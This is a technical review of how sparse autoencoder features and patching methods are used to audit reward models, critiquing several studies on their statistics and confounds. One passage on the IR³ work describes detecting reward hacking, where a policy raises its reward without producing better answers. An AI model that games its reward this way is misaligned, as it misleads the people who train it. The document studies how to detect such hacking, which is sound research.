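Shi and colleagues ranked features by the absolute value of s and asked GPT-4o to rate the top ones from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, based on texts where each was active. They kept the 32 features rated 5. To check the ratings, they had people rate 500 random features on the same scale. The two ratings were identical for over 80% of features, differed by one or two points for around 15%, and never differed by more. However, a one-point difference is enough to move a feature on or off the shortlist. The people also saw the same example texts as GPT-4o, so the agreement shows only that both read the texts alike. GPT-4o's ratings clustered near 5 for the 100 features with the largest |s| but were spread over the scale for 100 random features, so the score does find features related to safety.

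It is less clear what the sign of the score s means. Shi and colleagues treat a positive s as a sign of safe behaviour, but the descriptions of two features conflict with this reading. The top feature, with s = 0.59, is at least 3.9 times as active on chosen answers as on rejected ones, yet GPT-4o described it as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Another feature, which they list as unsafe, was described as avoiding harm and promoting respect. The first feature may respond to harmful subjects, which are often mentioned in refusals to explain what is being refused. Or the descriptions may be wrong, as automatic labels often are.

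For the main test, Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to give each preference pair a safety score and ran the same retraining experiment they used to compare SAEs. They measured accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench, a public set of preference pairs for testing reward models. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters after damaging changes to 5% of the pairs, for each way of picking those pairs.

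| How the pairs were picked | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the data | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By reward difference | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's own scores | 91.9 | 76.8 | – | – |
| By the 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Picking pairs by reward difference lowered accuracy a lot in every category. Picking them by features lowered it for safety but hardly at all for chat, in both models. This result was fairly robust to the value of C used in the score. Making C ten times smaller or larger left the smaller model's safety accuracy at 70.1% and 68.9%, respectively. The choice of C mattered more at a changed share of 0.5%, where safety accuracy was 88.4% and 89.6%, compared with 83.1% for the original C.

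When Shi and colleagues removed pairs with low safety scores instead, the models improved a little. Removing 4% worked best, raising safety accuracy to 94.2% on the smaller model and 96.5% on the larger one, compared with 93.0% and 94.3% when a random 4% was removed. Chat accuracy was about 91% for both models. Some of the pairs with negative scores look like labelling errors. In one, the prompt asks how to exploit somebody's personal information unnoticed, and the chosen answer starts to help. But the score was also negative for a pair in which the user asks how to poison the atmosphere in a story and annotators preferred writing advice to a refusal. Discarding pairs like that would remove training examples that discourage needless refusals.

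So the features carry usable information about the dataset, but the experiment is much weaker evidence of how the original reward model computes its score. Each new reward model started from Llama-3.2, so the original affected it only through the choice of which pairs to alter. A feature that only detects a subject, and that no later layer uses, could guide that choice just as well. So might a text classifier trained to spot refusals, which the experiment did not test. Learning whether the reward model uses a feature requires changing the feature inside that model, which Shi and colleagues did in a small trial with one of the 32 features.

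### Wrong steps with high scores

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind process reward models' high scores for incorrect steps. These models score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem instead of only the finished answer. A search procedure proposes several next steps, keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores and continues from those, so one overrated mistake can make the final answer wrong. In one of their examples, a step that requires a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, gets a score of 0.973.

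They trained an SAE on each layer, using over 190,000 steps from 18,000 solutions. They then put steps that were mathematically wrong but had high scores in one group, and all other steps in a second group. For each feature they computed the two-sample t-statistic

t = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √( σ₁²/n₁ + σ₀²/n₀ )

where μ₁, σ₁² and n₁ are the mean, variance and number of steps in the first group, and μ₀, σ₀² and n₀ those in the second. Features with |t| above 4.0 went on the list, provided they were active at all. Song and colleagues then corrected the score by averaging over possible values of these features.

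The second group is a problem because it mixes correct steps with wrong steps that got low scores. Suppose that of 1,000 steps, 50 are wrong with high scores, 100 are wrong with low scores and 850 are correct. Suppose also that a feature has value 1 on half of all wrong steps, whatever their score, and 0 on every other step. Its mean is 0.5 on the 50 overrated mistakes and about 0.05 on the other 950 steps, which gives t ≈ 6.3, so the feature is selected. But it doesn't explain why some mistakes get high scores, and the reward model may even use it to lower the scores of mistakes. Comparing the 50 overrated mistakes with the 100 low-scoring ones would give a difference of zero and exclude the feature. Comparing overrated mistakes with correct steps that also scored high would similarly exclude features associated with high scores in general.

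The t-statistic also assumes independent observations. Steps from one search share a problem and often all their earlier steps, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of steps and the t-values are too large. The SAEs were also not very sparse. At layer 16 of one reward model, about 3,600 features were still active on average at the end of training, compared with the usual 20 to 100. With so many active, it is doubtful that each feature represents a single pattern. Song and colleagues found that intervening on the listed features lowered the scores of overrated steps by about 0.04 on average, while intervening on randomly picked features did almost nothing. This shows that the list has some connection with the score, but not that it isolates the cause of the overrating.

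### Good reasoning or finished answers

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (August 2026) describes a search for "good reasoning" features and then, unusually, critiques its own result. The researchers used solutions sampled during reinforcement learning, each with an automatic reward between −1 and 3. They labeled solutions with a reward of at least 2.0 as good reasoning and those with 0.5 or less as bad. After filtering out garbled text and canned refusals, they had 1,000 of each. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on these solutions at layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B.

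They measured separation with the silhouette, which is near 1 when every item lies much closer to its own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap. Over all features it was 0.005. They then kept only the features that individually distinguished the groups and projected those into two dimensions with UMAP, a method for mapping high-dimensional data. The silhouette rose to 0.79, and the map showed two clean clusters. A high silhouette was to be expected, however, because they had selected the features for separating the same two groups.

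To find out what their features were separating, the researchers examined the texts instead of the activations. They trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random good solution above a random bad one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. The phrases most typical of good solutions were "boxed", "final answer" and "therefore". A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of good solutions and 69% of bad ones. The section reserved for reasoning was properly closed in 100% of good solutions and 83% of bad ones. Good solutions were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453. A classifier using only length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer had an AUC of 0.70. The researchers concluded that their features mostly separated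 finished answers from unfinished ones.

They also ran the same 2,000 solutions through a Llama Scope SAE, which had not been trained on this dataset. None of its features passed the selection threshold, and the 50 features that differed most gave a silhouette score of only 0.02 after the same projection. So the clean clusters depended on training the SAE on the same texts used to test it.

The evidence against the "good reasoning" interpretation is convincing, but the evidence for completeness as the alternative is a little weaker than the title implies. The AUC of 0.70 has a spread of ±0.20. The word classifier still scored 0.83 after the answer-formatting phrases were removed, so the groups must differ in vocabulary in some other way, perhaps because some kinds of problem are easier to get right. These tests also examined only the texts, so they show that completeness could explain the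 clusters but don't show that the selected features respond to it. The two features the researchers examined closely were most active on mathematical symbols and on procedural words such as "formula" and "remember".

The researchers name one missing control, an SAE trained in the same way on solutions from the same source but not selected by reward. It would show whether selecting by reward makes a difference or only the subject matter does. They also ran no interventions and did not repeat the training with different random seeds. Another control could use the existing data. If 69% of the bad solutions contain a boxed answer, about 690 low-reward solutions could be compared with boxed good solutions of similar length, ideally for the same problems. This would remove most of the confound, and any feature that still separated the groups would be a better candidate for reasoning.

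### Checks before trusting a shortlist

Answer length affects both the sum and the average of a feature's activations. If a feature has activation 1 at the end of every sentence, and chosen answers have 12 sentences while rejected ones have 8, the sum makes it look like a preferred feature even though it does the same thing in both. Averaging removes this problem but makes a feature that fires exactly once per answer look weaker in the longer one. An auditor should compute the score both ways, then repeat both on pairs of nearly equal length. Guo and colleagues go further and compare only prompts with the same task, the same answer and the same number of tokens.

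Position is a related problem, because a feature tied to conclusions can be active only in answers that reach one. The auditor can test for this by cutting both answers at, say, 200 words and repeating the comparison. In the completeness study, this would have removed most of the boxed answers from both groups. If the reward model is a judge that sees both answers together, the auditor should also swap their order to exclude features that respond to whether an answer comes first or second.

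The best way to keep differences in topic from affecting the results is to compare answers to the same prompt, as preference pairs do. Song and colleagues' groups of steps and the good and bad solutions are not matched by prompt, so features for geometry or for hard problems could end up on either list. Even within a pair, the subject may differ, since one answer can refuse while the other gives instructions. Training a simple text classifier on the pairs shows how well words alone separate preferred from rejected answers.

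Finally, with thousands of features, some will seem to separate preferred from rejected answers by chance. At a significance level of 0.01, a dictionary of 16,384 features gives about 164 false discoveries when no feature is related to the labels. Song and colleagues' threshold of 4.0 is much stricter and would give about two per layer searched with a dictionary of 32,768. Shi and colleagues' score has no such threshold, but a permutation test can supply one. The auditor randomly swaps the labels "chosen" and "rejected" within each pair, recomputes every score and records the largest, then repeats this a thousand times. A score from the original labels that exceeds 95% of those maxima is unlikely to be due to chance.

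*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a method that allows a limited share of false discoveries. It gives each feature an artificial copy that has the same correlations with other features but no link of its own to the label. A classifier is trained on originals and copies together, and each is scored by how much the classifier relies on it. A useless feature should score below its copy about as often as above it, so the number of features that score well below their copies estimates how many scored well above theirs by chance. On film reviews and a 70-million-parameter model, 129 of the 512 most active features passed with a target of 10% false discoveries, which means that at most 11 scored below their copies by the same margin. The limit on false discoveries depends on how realistic the copies are, and Enkhbayar made them from a normal distribution, which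 is a rough fit for activations that are often exactly zero.

Statistical corrections of this kind guard against chance findings but not confounds. A feature that tracks boxed answers would easily pass them all, because its link to the reward is real. The corrections also require fresh data for the final measurement. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selects features on one part of the data and evaluates them on another, alongside control features with similar firing rates and mean activations. This matching is needed because a feature that is active nearly everywhere can look important for that reason alone. When the paper ranked features by firing rate, all the supposedly most interpretable ones had "the" as their top token.

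## Splitting a reward into feature contributions

The shortlist supports only the activation claim. To test the contribution claim, an auditor can use the reward direction w_r to split the reward into one term per feature.

An SAE gives the activation as

h = b_pre + Σ z_i d_i + e

where e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. Substituting this into r = w_r · h + b gives

r = Σ z_i a_i + (w_r · b_pre + b) + w_r · e, where a_i = w_r · d_i

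Each term z_i a_i is one feature's direct contribution. The number a_i, which Nadaf calls the feature's reward alignment, depends only on weights, so an auditor can compute it for the whole dictionary without running the reward model on any text. The bracket is a constant, and the last term is the part of the reward that the features miss. In a preference pair the constant cancels:

r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) = Σ (z_i⁺ − z_i⁻) a_i + w_r · (e⁺ − e⁻)

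In an invented example, an SAE has two features, A with alignment 0.5 and B with alignment −0.4, and the constant is 0.1. Feature A has activation 3 on the chosen answer and 1 on the rejected one, and feature B has activation 2 on both.

| Term | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feature B | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
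| True reward | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The features account for 1.0 of the true reward difference of 1.2, and reconstruction error accounts for the other 0.2. Feature B contributes most to the rejected answer's reward but nothing to the preference, so an auditor should split the reward difference between features, rather than each answer's reward. The errors mostly cancel here because the SAE misses similar amounts of reward in both answers. If the rejected answer's error had been −0.3, its true reward would have been −0.5, and error would have accounted for 0.8 of a difference of 1.8.

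Features are better ranked by the average of (z_i⁺ − z_i⁻) a_i over many pairs than by the alignment a_i alone, though computing the alignment takes almost no compute. Doubling d_i and halving z_i doubles the alignment without changing any contribution. Nadaf's library avoids this problem by rescaling each decoder direction to length 1. Even then, a feature with a high alignment may be active on only one answer in ten thousand.

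### The final norm and the later layers

The split is exact, error term included, if the SAE reads the same vector as the linear layer. Most SAEs read the residual stream, and in Llama models a normalisation step comes between the two:

r = w_r · (g ⊙ h) / s(h) + b

Here s(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h, g is a vector of learned gains, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The auditor can fold the gains into w_r because they are fixed, but not s(h), which varies from answer to answer.

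Suppose a feature has activation 4 on both answers and an alignment of 1.2 before scaling. If s is 2.0 for the chosen answer and 2.4 for the rejected one, the feature contributes 2.4 and 2.0, which adds 0.4 to the reward difference although the feature is equally active on both. The constant from b_pre also no longer cancels, and ablating one feature changes s and therefore the contribution of every other feature. An auditor can avoid these problems by training the SAE on activations taken after the norm. If the SAE was trained on the residual stream, the next best option is to divide each term by the answer's own s and treat s as fixed.

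Nadaf treats the norm as part of w_r when projecting activations but leaves it in place when the model computes real rewards, and calls the mismatch small. That may be acceptable for tracing a preference through the layers, the library's main use. Nadaf also describes a check that all the contributions and b add up to the model's own score. In a model with a final norm, they can do so only after division by s.

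Features from earlier layers raise a larger problem. The final activation is the activation at layer ℓ plus everything the later layers add, so for an SAE at layer ℓ the split becomes (leaving the norm aside)

r = Σ z_i a_i + constant + w_r · e + w_r · (outputs of later layers)

The algebra is still correct, but the last term may make up most of the reward, and the later layers compute their outputs partly from the same features. So the direct contribution of an early feature includes only the part of its influence that passes straight through the residual stream.

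### Where the preference forms

How much an auditor loses by using an early layer depends on how much of the reward difference already lies along w_r at that layer. The reward-lens library measures this by applying the reward head to the residual stream after every layer:

r^(ℓ) = w_r · h^(ℓ) + b

This method adapts the logit lens, an older technique that applies a language model's unembedding to its intermediate layers. For each preference pair, Nadaf recorded the depth, as a fraction of the model's layers, at which the difference between the two answers' scores first reached half its final value. The models were Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM, which scores an answer on 19 objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Each quality had 200 RewardBench pairs, except verbosity, which had 95. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of this depth,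 and the mean size of the final difference in each model's own units.

| Quality | Skywork depth | Skywork difference | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

In Skywork, half of the difference typically appears only around layer 29 of 32, so for most pairs, an SAE in the middle of the model could directly account for less than half of the preference. The SAEs that Sun and colleagues borrowed are from much earlier in the model, at layers 0 to 9.

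Splitting the reward by component gives a consistent result. Nadaf projected the output of every attention and MLP block onto w_r and found the last MLP among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs, in both models and for all three qualities reported. On Skywork, the other components near the top were the MLPs just before it. These contributions differed from the effects Nadaf measured by patching.

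The model may compute its preference before that preference appears along w_r. For example, layer 15 might represent the better answer clearly in some other direction, which the last few layers then rotate into w_r. The lens would show nothing until the rotation.

Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its many objectives, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, ArmoRM has no single reward direction, so the library uses an unweighted average of its 19 objective directions, whereas the model combines them differently for each prompt. Second, the measure is fragile when the final difference is small, because a chance fluctuation in an early layer can then cross the halfway mark. ArmoRM's four depths increase in the same order as its final differences, which range from 0.02 for correctness to 0.10 for safety, as we would expect if small differences led to early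 crossings. Four points are too few to settle the question, but Skywork shows no such pattern.

Another of Nadaf's experiments roughly tests how good each reward direction is. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, added multiples of each to the last token's activation, and measured how fast the reward changed. The library does this at the final layer by default. If only the norm and the linear head follow, the rate should be close to a constant times the cosine between the concept's direction and w_r. On Skywork, the ratio of rate to cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts, so the linear arithmetic works well there. This also means that almost any direction added at that point would produce a straight-line response, which Nadaf takes as a sign that the model represents agreement linearly. On ArmoRM, the ratio varies from about 0.05 to 0.10,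 so the average direction is a poor guide to how much a given change will move the score.

### The split by features

Nadaf has not run the decomposition into SAE features on either model, though the library contains code for it and the paper lists it as the next high-priority experiment. The experiment would test whether a few features have much larger alignments than the rest, and whether a small set of top features explains most of the variation in reward on new answers. If the top features don't explain most of it, an auditor can't summarise a reward in a short list of features, even if the algebra is accurate.

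In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a decomposition of this kind on a substitute reward model. They had the policy from before and after tuning, but not the reward model used to tune it. They trained the substitute to pick the tuned policy's answer out of a set in which all the other answers came from the untuned policy. In their experiments, its scores had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward. They then trained an SAE on the substitute's activations just before the head, with a loss that also penalises error along the reward direction, so the features should miss little of the score. This gives a list of the terms z_i a_i for each answer, which they call a reward scorecard. The scorecard explains the substitute but is weak evidence about the original reward model, because two reward models can rank answers almost identically while using different features.

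Beigi and colleagues look for features behind reward hacking, where a policy raises its reward without giving better answers, by comparing contributions on known examples of hacking with contributions in general. They flag a feature if its mean contribution on the hacked examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual mean. The size of the alignment a_i doesn't affect the result, because multiplying a_i by ten multiplies both the mean shift and the standard deviation by ten. A feature that adds 0.001 to the reward can therefore pass as easily as one that adds 2. In effect, the test is a candidate score based on activation, plus a check that the alignment is positive. An auditor who wants to know which features matter for the reward should also look at the unscaled contributions.

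### A reward model built from features

Zhang and colleagues build a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of features, rather than explaining an existing model. They train it in two stages, beginning with an ordinary TopK SAE on the activations halfway through a Llama-3 model. The SAE's training data come from about 50 million sequences of web text and, as in Shi and colleagues' second stage, include only the activation at the last token of each sentence. The dictionary has 16 times as many features as the activation has entries. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this gives 65,536 features, with 192 active at a time.

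In the second stage they discard every layer above the SAE. They discard the decoder too, and attach a linear head to the encoder's output:

r = Σ z_i w_i

Training on 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss updates the head and all the layers below the encoder, while the encoder stays frozen. The finished model has about 4.3 billion parameters because half of the original layers were removed.

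SARM avoids most of the difficulties described so far. It doesn't reconstruct the activation, so none of the reward can come from reconstruction error. Only the head comes after the features, so no later layers process them and no norm rescales them. The contribution claim and the steering claim are therefore the same, provided the TopK step doesn't replace an ablated feature with another.

To show that the weights give control over the model, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the answers in RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of RewardBench. The scores of chosen answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while the scores of all other answers, which they pooled into a second group, hardly changed. They conclude that the features are causally controllable.

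Control over the score is guaranteed, however, because multiplying the weight by c changes every score by exactly (c − 1) w_i z_i, whatever the feature means. The experiment measures where the feature is active. It shows that the activation pattern carries over from one dataset to another, but not that the model became better at preferring safe answers. If the feature were equally active on the chosen and the rejected answer to each safety prompt, scores in the first group, the chosen answers, would still rise, but no preference would change. The rise in the rejected answers would be hard to see because they are a minority of the second group, which also contains all the answers on other subjects. Plotting the reward difference within each safety pair, before and after the weight change, would have been more informative.

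### What the RewardBench 2 scores show

SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and the full-depth Skywork model at 71.8. So a reward model can compute its entire score from a few hundred active features without losing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also tried an SAE trained on every token and a layer of the same size with random initial weights as encoders in the same position.

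| Encoder | Overall | Factuality | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.4 | 65.7 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |
| SAE, every token | 71.5 | 68.0 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| SAE, sentence endings | 73.6 | 68.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |

The overall score also includes a sixth category, instruction following. Zhang and colleagues take the 5.2-point gap as confirmation that SARM relies on structured, interpretable features. The gap is probably real, since changing the size or sparsity of the SAE in a smaller version moved the overall score by at most about two points. But nearly half of the gap comes from the Ties category, and the random encoder did slightly better on mathematics.

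The random encoder, whose units started out with no meaning, still reached 68.4, above ArmoRM's 66.5. A model can therefore score well with features that nobody could interpret, so SARM's benchmark score isn't evidence that its features are interpretable. A pretrained encoder may score higher simply because it passes on more of the information in the activation.

The smaller version also gives evidence about where in the model preferences form. It scored 62.5 with the SAE at layer 14 of 28, 62.9 with the SAE at the last layer, and 36.2 with the SAE at layer 7. After suitable training, the first half of the model is therefore enough to judge answers about as well as the whole model. Skywork's preference may appear late more because of where its training put the head than because of how much computation the judgement needs.

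### Whether SARM's features keep their meaning

Zhang and colleagues base their case for interpretability on an SAE that learned its features from an ordinary language model. Freezing the encoder is meant to preserve those features, but the second stage of training changes the layers that produce the encoder's input, so a unit may no longer represent the same feature.

Suppose a unit was active on calculations in the original model and the head gives it a positive weight. The Bradley-Terry loss then falls whenever the unit is more active on chosen answers than on rejected ones, whatever the subject. Training can achieve this by changing the lower layers so that any careful answer activates the unit. The unit would then have become a general signal of approval, even though the encoder's weights had not changed. Nothing in the loss penalises this, because the reconstruction term was removed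 along with the decoder.

The size of this drift is unknown, though it may be small because the learning rate was low and training lasted three epochs. Zhang and colleagues could measure it by running the same texts through the original and trained layers and comparing each unit's activations. They could also restore the discarded decoder and check how well it still reconstructs the activations.

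They avoid one form of the problem by naming the features only after training. They ran the finished model on RM-Bench, another set of preference pairs, collected the passages on which each feature was active, and had GPT-4o describe what the passages had in common. The descriptions therefore apply to the trained model rather than the model it was trained from. But they depend on GPT-4o's reading of a few passages, and some of the published examples are unconvincing. One of the three passages printed for the feature labelled as ethical considerations, which has a weight of +0.0007, is a closing line inviting the user to ask further questions. If that is typical, the model may be rewarding polite endings. The examples for the derogatory and offensive content feature include a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. One sentence about reusable code appears as an example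 for both the calculations feature and the general advice feature.

A stricter test of a label would be whether it predicts where the feature is active on texts that GPT-4o had not seen. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test, and they acknowledge that some features may have unclear meanings. So we can see exactly how SARM calculates a score from its features, but explaining that score in words depends on labels that haven't been tested this way.

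### A frozen model with chosen directions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, leave the language model unchanged, which rules out drift during reward training. They run each answer through a frozen Gemma or Llama model and apply a published SAE to the last token. They compare how often each feature is active on chosen and rejected answers, and keep the 128 features with the largest gap in each direction. For each feature, they take the dot product of the activation h with the decoder direction d_i. A small neural network, the only part they train, turns these 256 numbers into a score.

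The price is that the score no longer splits into features. The small network is non-linear, so the effect of one input depends on the others. The inputs aren't feature activations either. By the SAE's own equation,

h · d_i = b_pre · d_i + Σ z_j (d_j · d_i) + e · d_i

so every active feature whose direction overlaps with d_i leaks into the number, which can be large even when feature i is inactive. Liu and colleagues made this choice because it was more accurate. With Gemma-2-9B, the correct answer won in the following percentages of pairs:

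| Input to the small network | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Chosen decoder directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

Random directions did about as well as the activations of the chosen features, and the chosen directions did only 1.4 to 2.9 points better. As with SARM, most of the accuracy can be reached without meaningful features. Using the whole activation did as well as the best alternative or slightly better.

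Liu and colleagues argue that the chosen directions are better for filtering a policy's training data. In their tests, the policy scored higher when the reward model doing the filtering used the chosen directions instead of the whole activation, by 1.2 points on safety, 0.9 on red-teaming and 0.3 on truthfulness. The two safety test sets have 1,000 examples each, which gives each accuracy a standard error of roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points, so gaps this small are weak evidence without repeated runs.

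## Measuring causal effects by patching and by gradients

A feature's direct contribution leaves out its effects through later layers. To include these effects, an auditor can change the feature while the model runs and measure how the score changes, which tests the steering claim. Each change needs its own run of the model, so testing a whole dictionary is slow. Gradients estimate the effect of every feature at once, but some of these estimates are badly wrong.

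### Activation patching

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to measure how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Suppose adding Markdown to an answer raises its score by 0.5, and an auditor wants to know how much of that increase passes through one Markdown feature at layer 8. The auditor runs the model on the plain answer, but sets the feature to its value on the Markdown version before running the later layers. If the score rises by 0.3, the indirect effect through that feature is 0.3. To measure the effect of everything else, the auditor runs the model on the Markdown version with the feature held at its plain value, and compares the score with that of the plain answer. The two effects might not add up to 0.5, because the feature may interact with others.

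Activation patching replaces an activation in any part of a neural network with another value. For one SAE feature, replacing the activation z_i with z_i′ means adding (z_i′ − z_i) d_i to the residual stream, which leaves the other features and the reconstruction error unchanged. Researchers use four common forms of the method to answer different questions.

| Form | Text the model runs on | New value of the feature | Question |
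|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Chosen answer | Its value on the rejected answer | Does the high score depend on this feature? |
| Denoising | Rejected answer | Its value on the chosen answer | Is this feature enough to raise the score? |
| Zero replacement | Both answers | 0 | What does the feature's presence add? |
| Mean replacement | Both answers | Its average over many texts | What does its departure from the usual value add? |

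Replacing a feature's activation with zero or with its mean gives similar results when the feature is usually off. But setting a feature to zero can push the model outside its normal range if the feature is active on almost every token, because zero is then an unusual value.

A reward model outputs a single number, so the auditor doesn't have to choose two words and compare their probabilities, as researchers do with language models. Noising changes only the chosen answer's run, so the change in its score is also the change in the reward difference. Nadaf's library can divide this change by the original difference, which gives 1 when a patch removes the whole preference. With zero and mean replacement, the auditor should edit both answers, because if ablating a feature lowers both scores by two points, the preference hasn't changed.

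The auditor should also measure the reward difference D rather than the predicted probability σ(D). At D = 5 the probability is already 0.993, and changing D by one point moves it by only about 0.01, so an important feature would appear to have very little effect.

Language-model researchers usually patch between two prompts of equal length that differ in one word, such as a name. This is harder with preference pairs, because the two answers differ throughout and a token in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. Zero and mean replacement avoid this problem because they need no second text.

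The main drawback of patching is that it is slow. Testing N features takes N forward runs per text, plus one or two for the original scores. On one A100 graphics processor, Nadaf's library took about 30 minutes to patch the 64 attention and MLP blocks of Skywork for a single pair, or 28 seconds per block. At that speed, patching a dictionary of 16,384 features would take more than five days per pair. Skipping the features that are inactive on the text saves much of that time, but patching hundreds of pairs would still take too long.

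### Estimating every patch from one gradient

Nanda (2023), in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut. Let M(a) be the score as a function of some activation a, and let δ be the change that a patch would make to it. The true effect of the patch and its estimate are

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

where ∇M(a) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the score with respect to each entry of a. The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at the same rate all the way from a to a + δ.

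For an SAE feature, the estimate is a sum over tokens:

Δ̂_i = Σ_t (z′_it − z_it) (d_i · G_t)

Here G_t is the gradient of the score with respect to the residual stream at token t. One forward and one backward pass give G_t for every token. Each feature then requires only a few multiplications, so a dictionary of 16,384 features takes hardly longer than one of ten. Noising needs one more forward pass to get the values z′ from the other answer.

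Suppose a Markdown feature has activation 4 on an asterisk in the middle of an answer. Its direct contribution there is zero, but the gradient includes the feature's effect on the last token through attention. If d_i · G_t is 0.05 at the asterisk, ablating the feature should lower the score by about 0.2. At the last layer, ignoring the norm, the gradient is w_r, so the estimated effect of ablation is the negative of the direct contribution. Attribution patching therefore extends the direct decomposition to earlier layers, but it treats those layers as linear. The 2024 preference-model study relied on such estimates.

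### Redundant features and integrated gradients

A small invented reward model shows where both methods can mislead. It has a feature f₁ for headings and a feature f₂ for bold type, and its score is

r = 4 · min(1, f₁ + f₂)

Both features have activation 1, so the score is 4. The model adds four points for visible formatting, and bold type adds nothing more once an answer has headings. The table shows how much of the score each method assigns to each feature.

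| Method | f₁ | f₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature while the other stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient with both features on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one feature while the other is off | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients, both features together | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing both features lowers the reward by 4, but removing either one alone has no effect. An auditor who ablates them one at a time may therefore conclude that the model doesn't reward formatting. The gradient also gives zero for each feature. These zeros are correct for each feature alone, but they don't measure the effect of removing both.

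Adding up the effects of removing features one at a time can also overstate their combined effect. Suppose r = 4 · max(0, f₁ + f₂ − 1), where each feature is 0 or 1. The reward is 4 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature lowers the reward by 4, so the separate effects add up to 8, but removing both lowers it by only 4.

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), average the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. If the features move in a straight line from baseline values z⁰ to their actual values z, feature i gets

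IG_i = (z_i − z_i⁰) · average of ∂r/∂z_i along the path

In the example, both features rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for each is 4 until they reach one half, then 0 because their sum exceeds 1. The average slope is 2, so each feature gets a share of 2. The shares always add up to the total change in the score, for any smooth enough function and any number of features. But the equal split is a convention, because either feature alone would have raised the score by the full 4.

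The last row of the table uses a different path, on which f₁ goes from 0 to 1 while f₂ stays at 1. The sum never falls below 1, so the slope is zero throughout. In general, integrating the gradient along a path that moves one feature alone gives the effect of patching that feature alone, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Researchers call both versions integrated gradients, so an auditor needs to check which path a paper used. With S steps, the joint path takes S forward and backward passes for all features together, while separate paths take S passes for each feature, which is more than patching it directly.

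With a preference pair, the auditor can run the joint path once for each answer, starting from a state in which every feature is off but the reconstruction error remains. If r₀⁺ and r₀⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers in that state, then

D = Σ IG_i⁺ − Σ IG_i⁻ + (r₀⁺ − r₀⁻)

The bracketed term is the part of the preference that remains when all features are off, and no features at that layer can explain it. No real text turns all the features off, so the shares depend partly on how the model behaves far from its usual inputs.

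### Circuits and graphs of features

The methods so far cover one layer. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025) applies them throughout a language model, with SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. It writes each activation as a sum of features plus an error term, and estimates the effect of every feature and every error term on the output by attribution patching or integrated gradients. Features with large effects become the nodes of a circuit. Further gradients estimate each node's effect on later nodes, which gives the connections between them.

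As with a single SAE, keeping the error terms preserves the model's original score when nothing is edited. It also lets the auditor measure the effect of each error term. If the error at layer 12 affects the reward difference more than any feature there does, the auditor knows that the features at that layer miss something important.

Finding the nodes takes the same few passes as before, and finding the connections takes roughly one more backward pass for each node the auditor keeps. Adapting the method to a reward model mostly means replacing the word probabilities with the score. Getting the required SAEs at many layers, all fitting the reward model, is harder.

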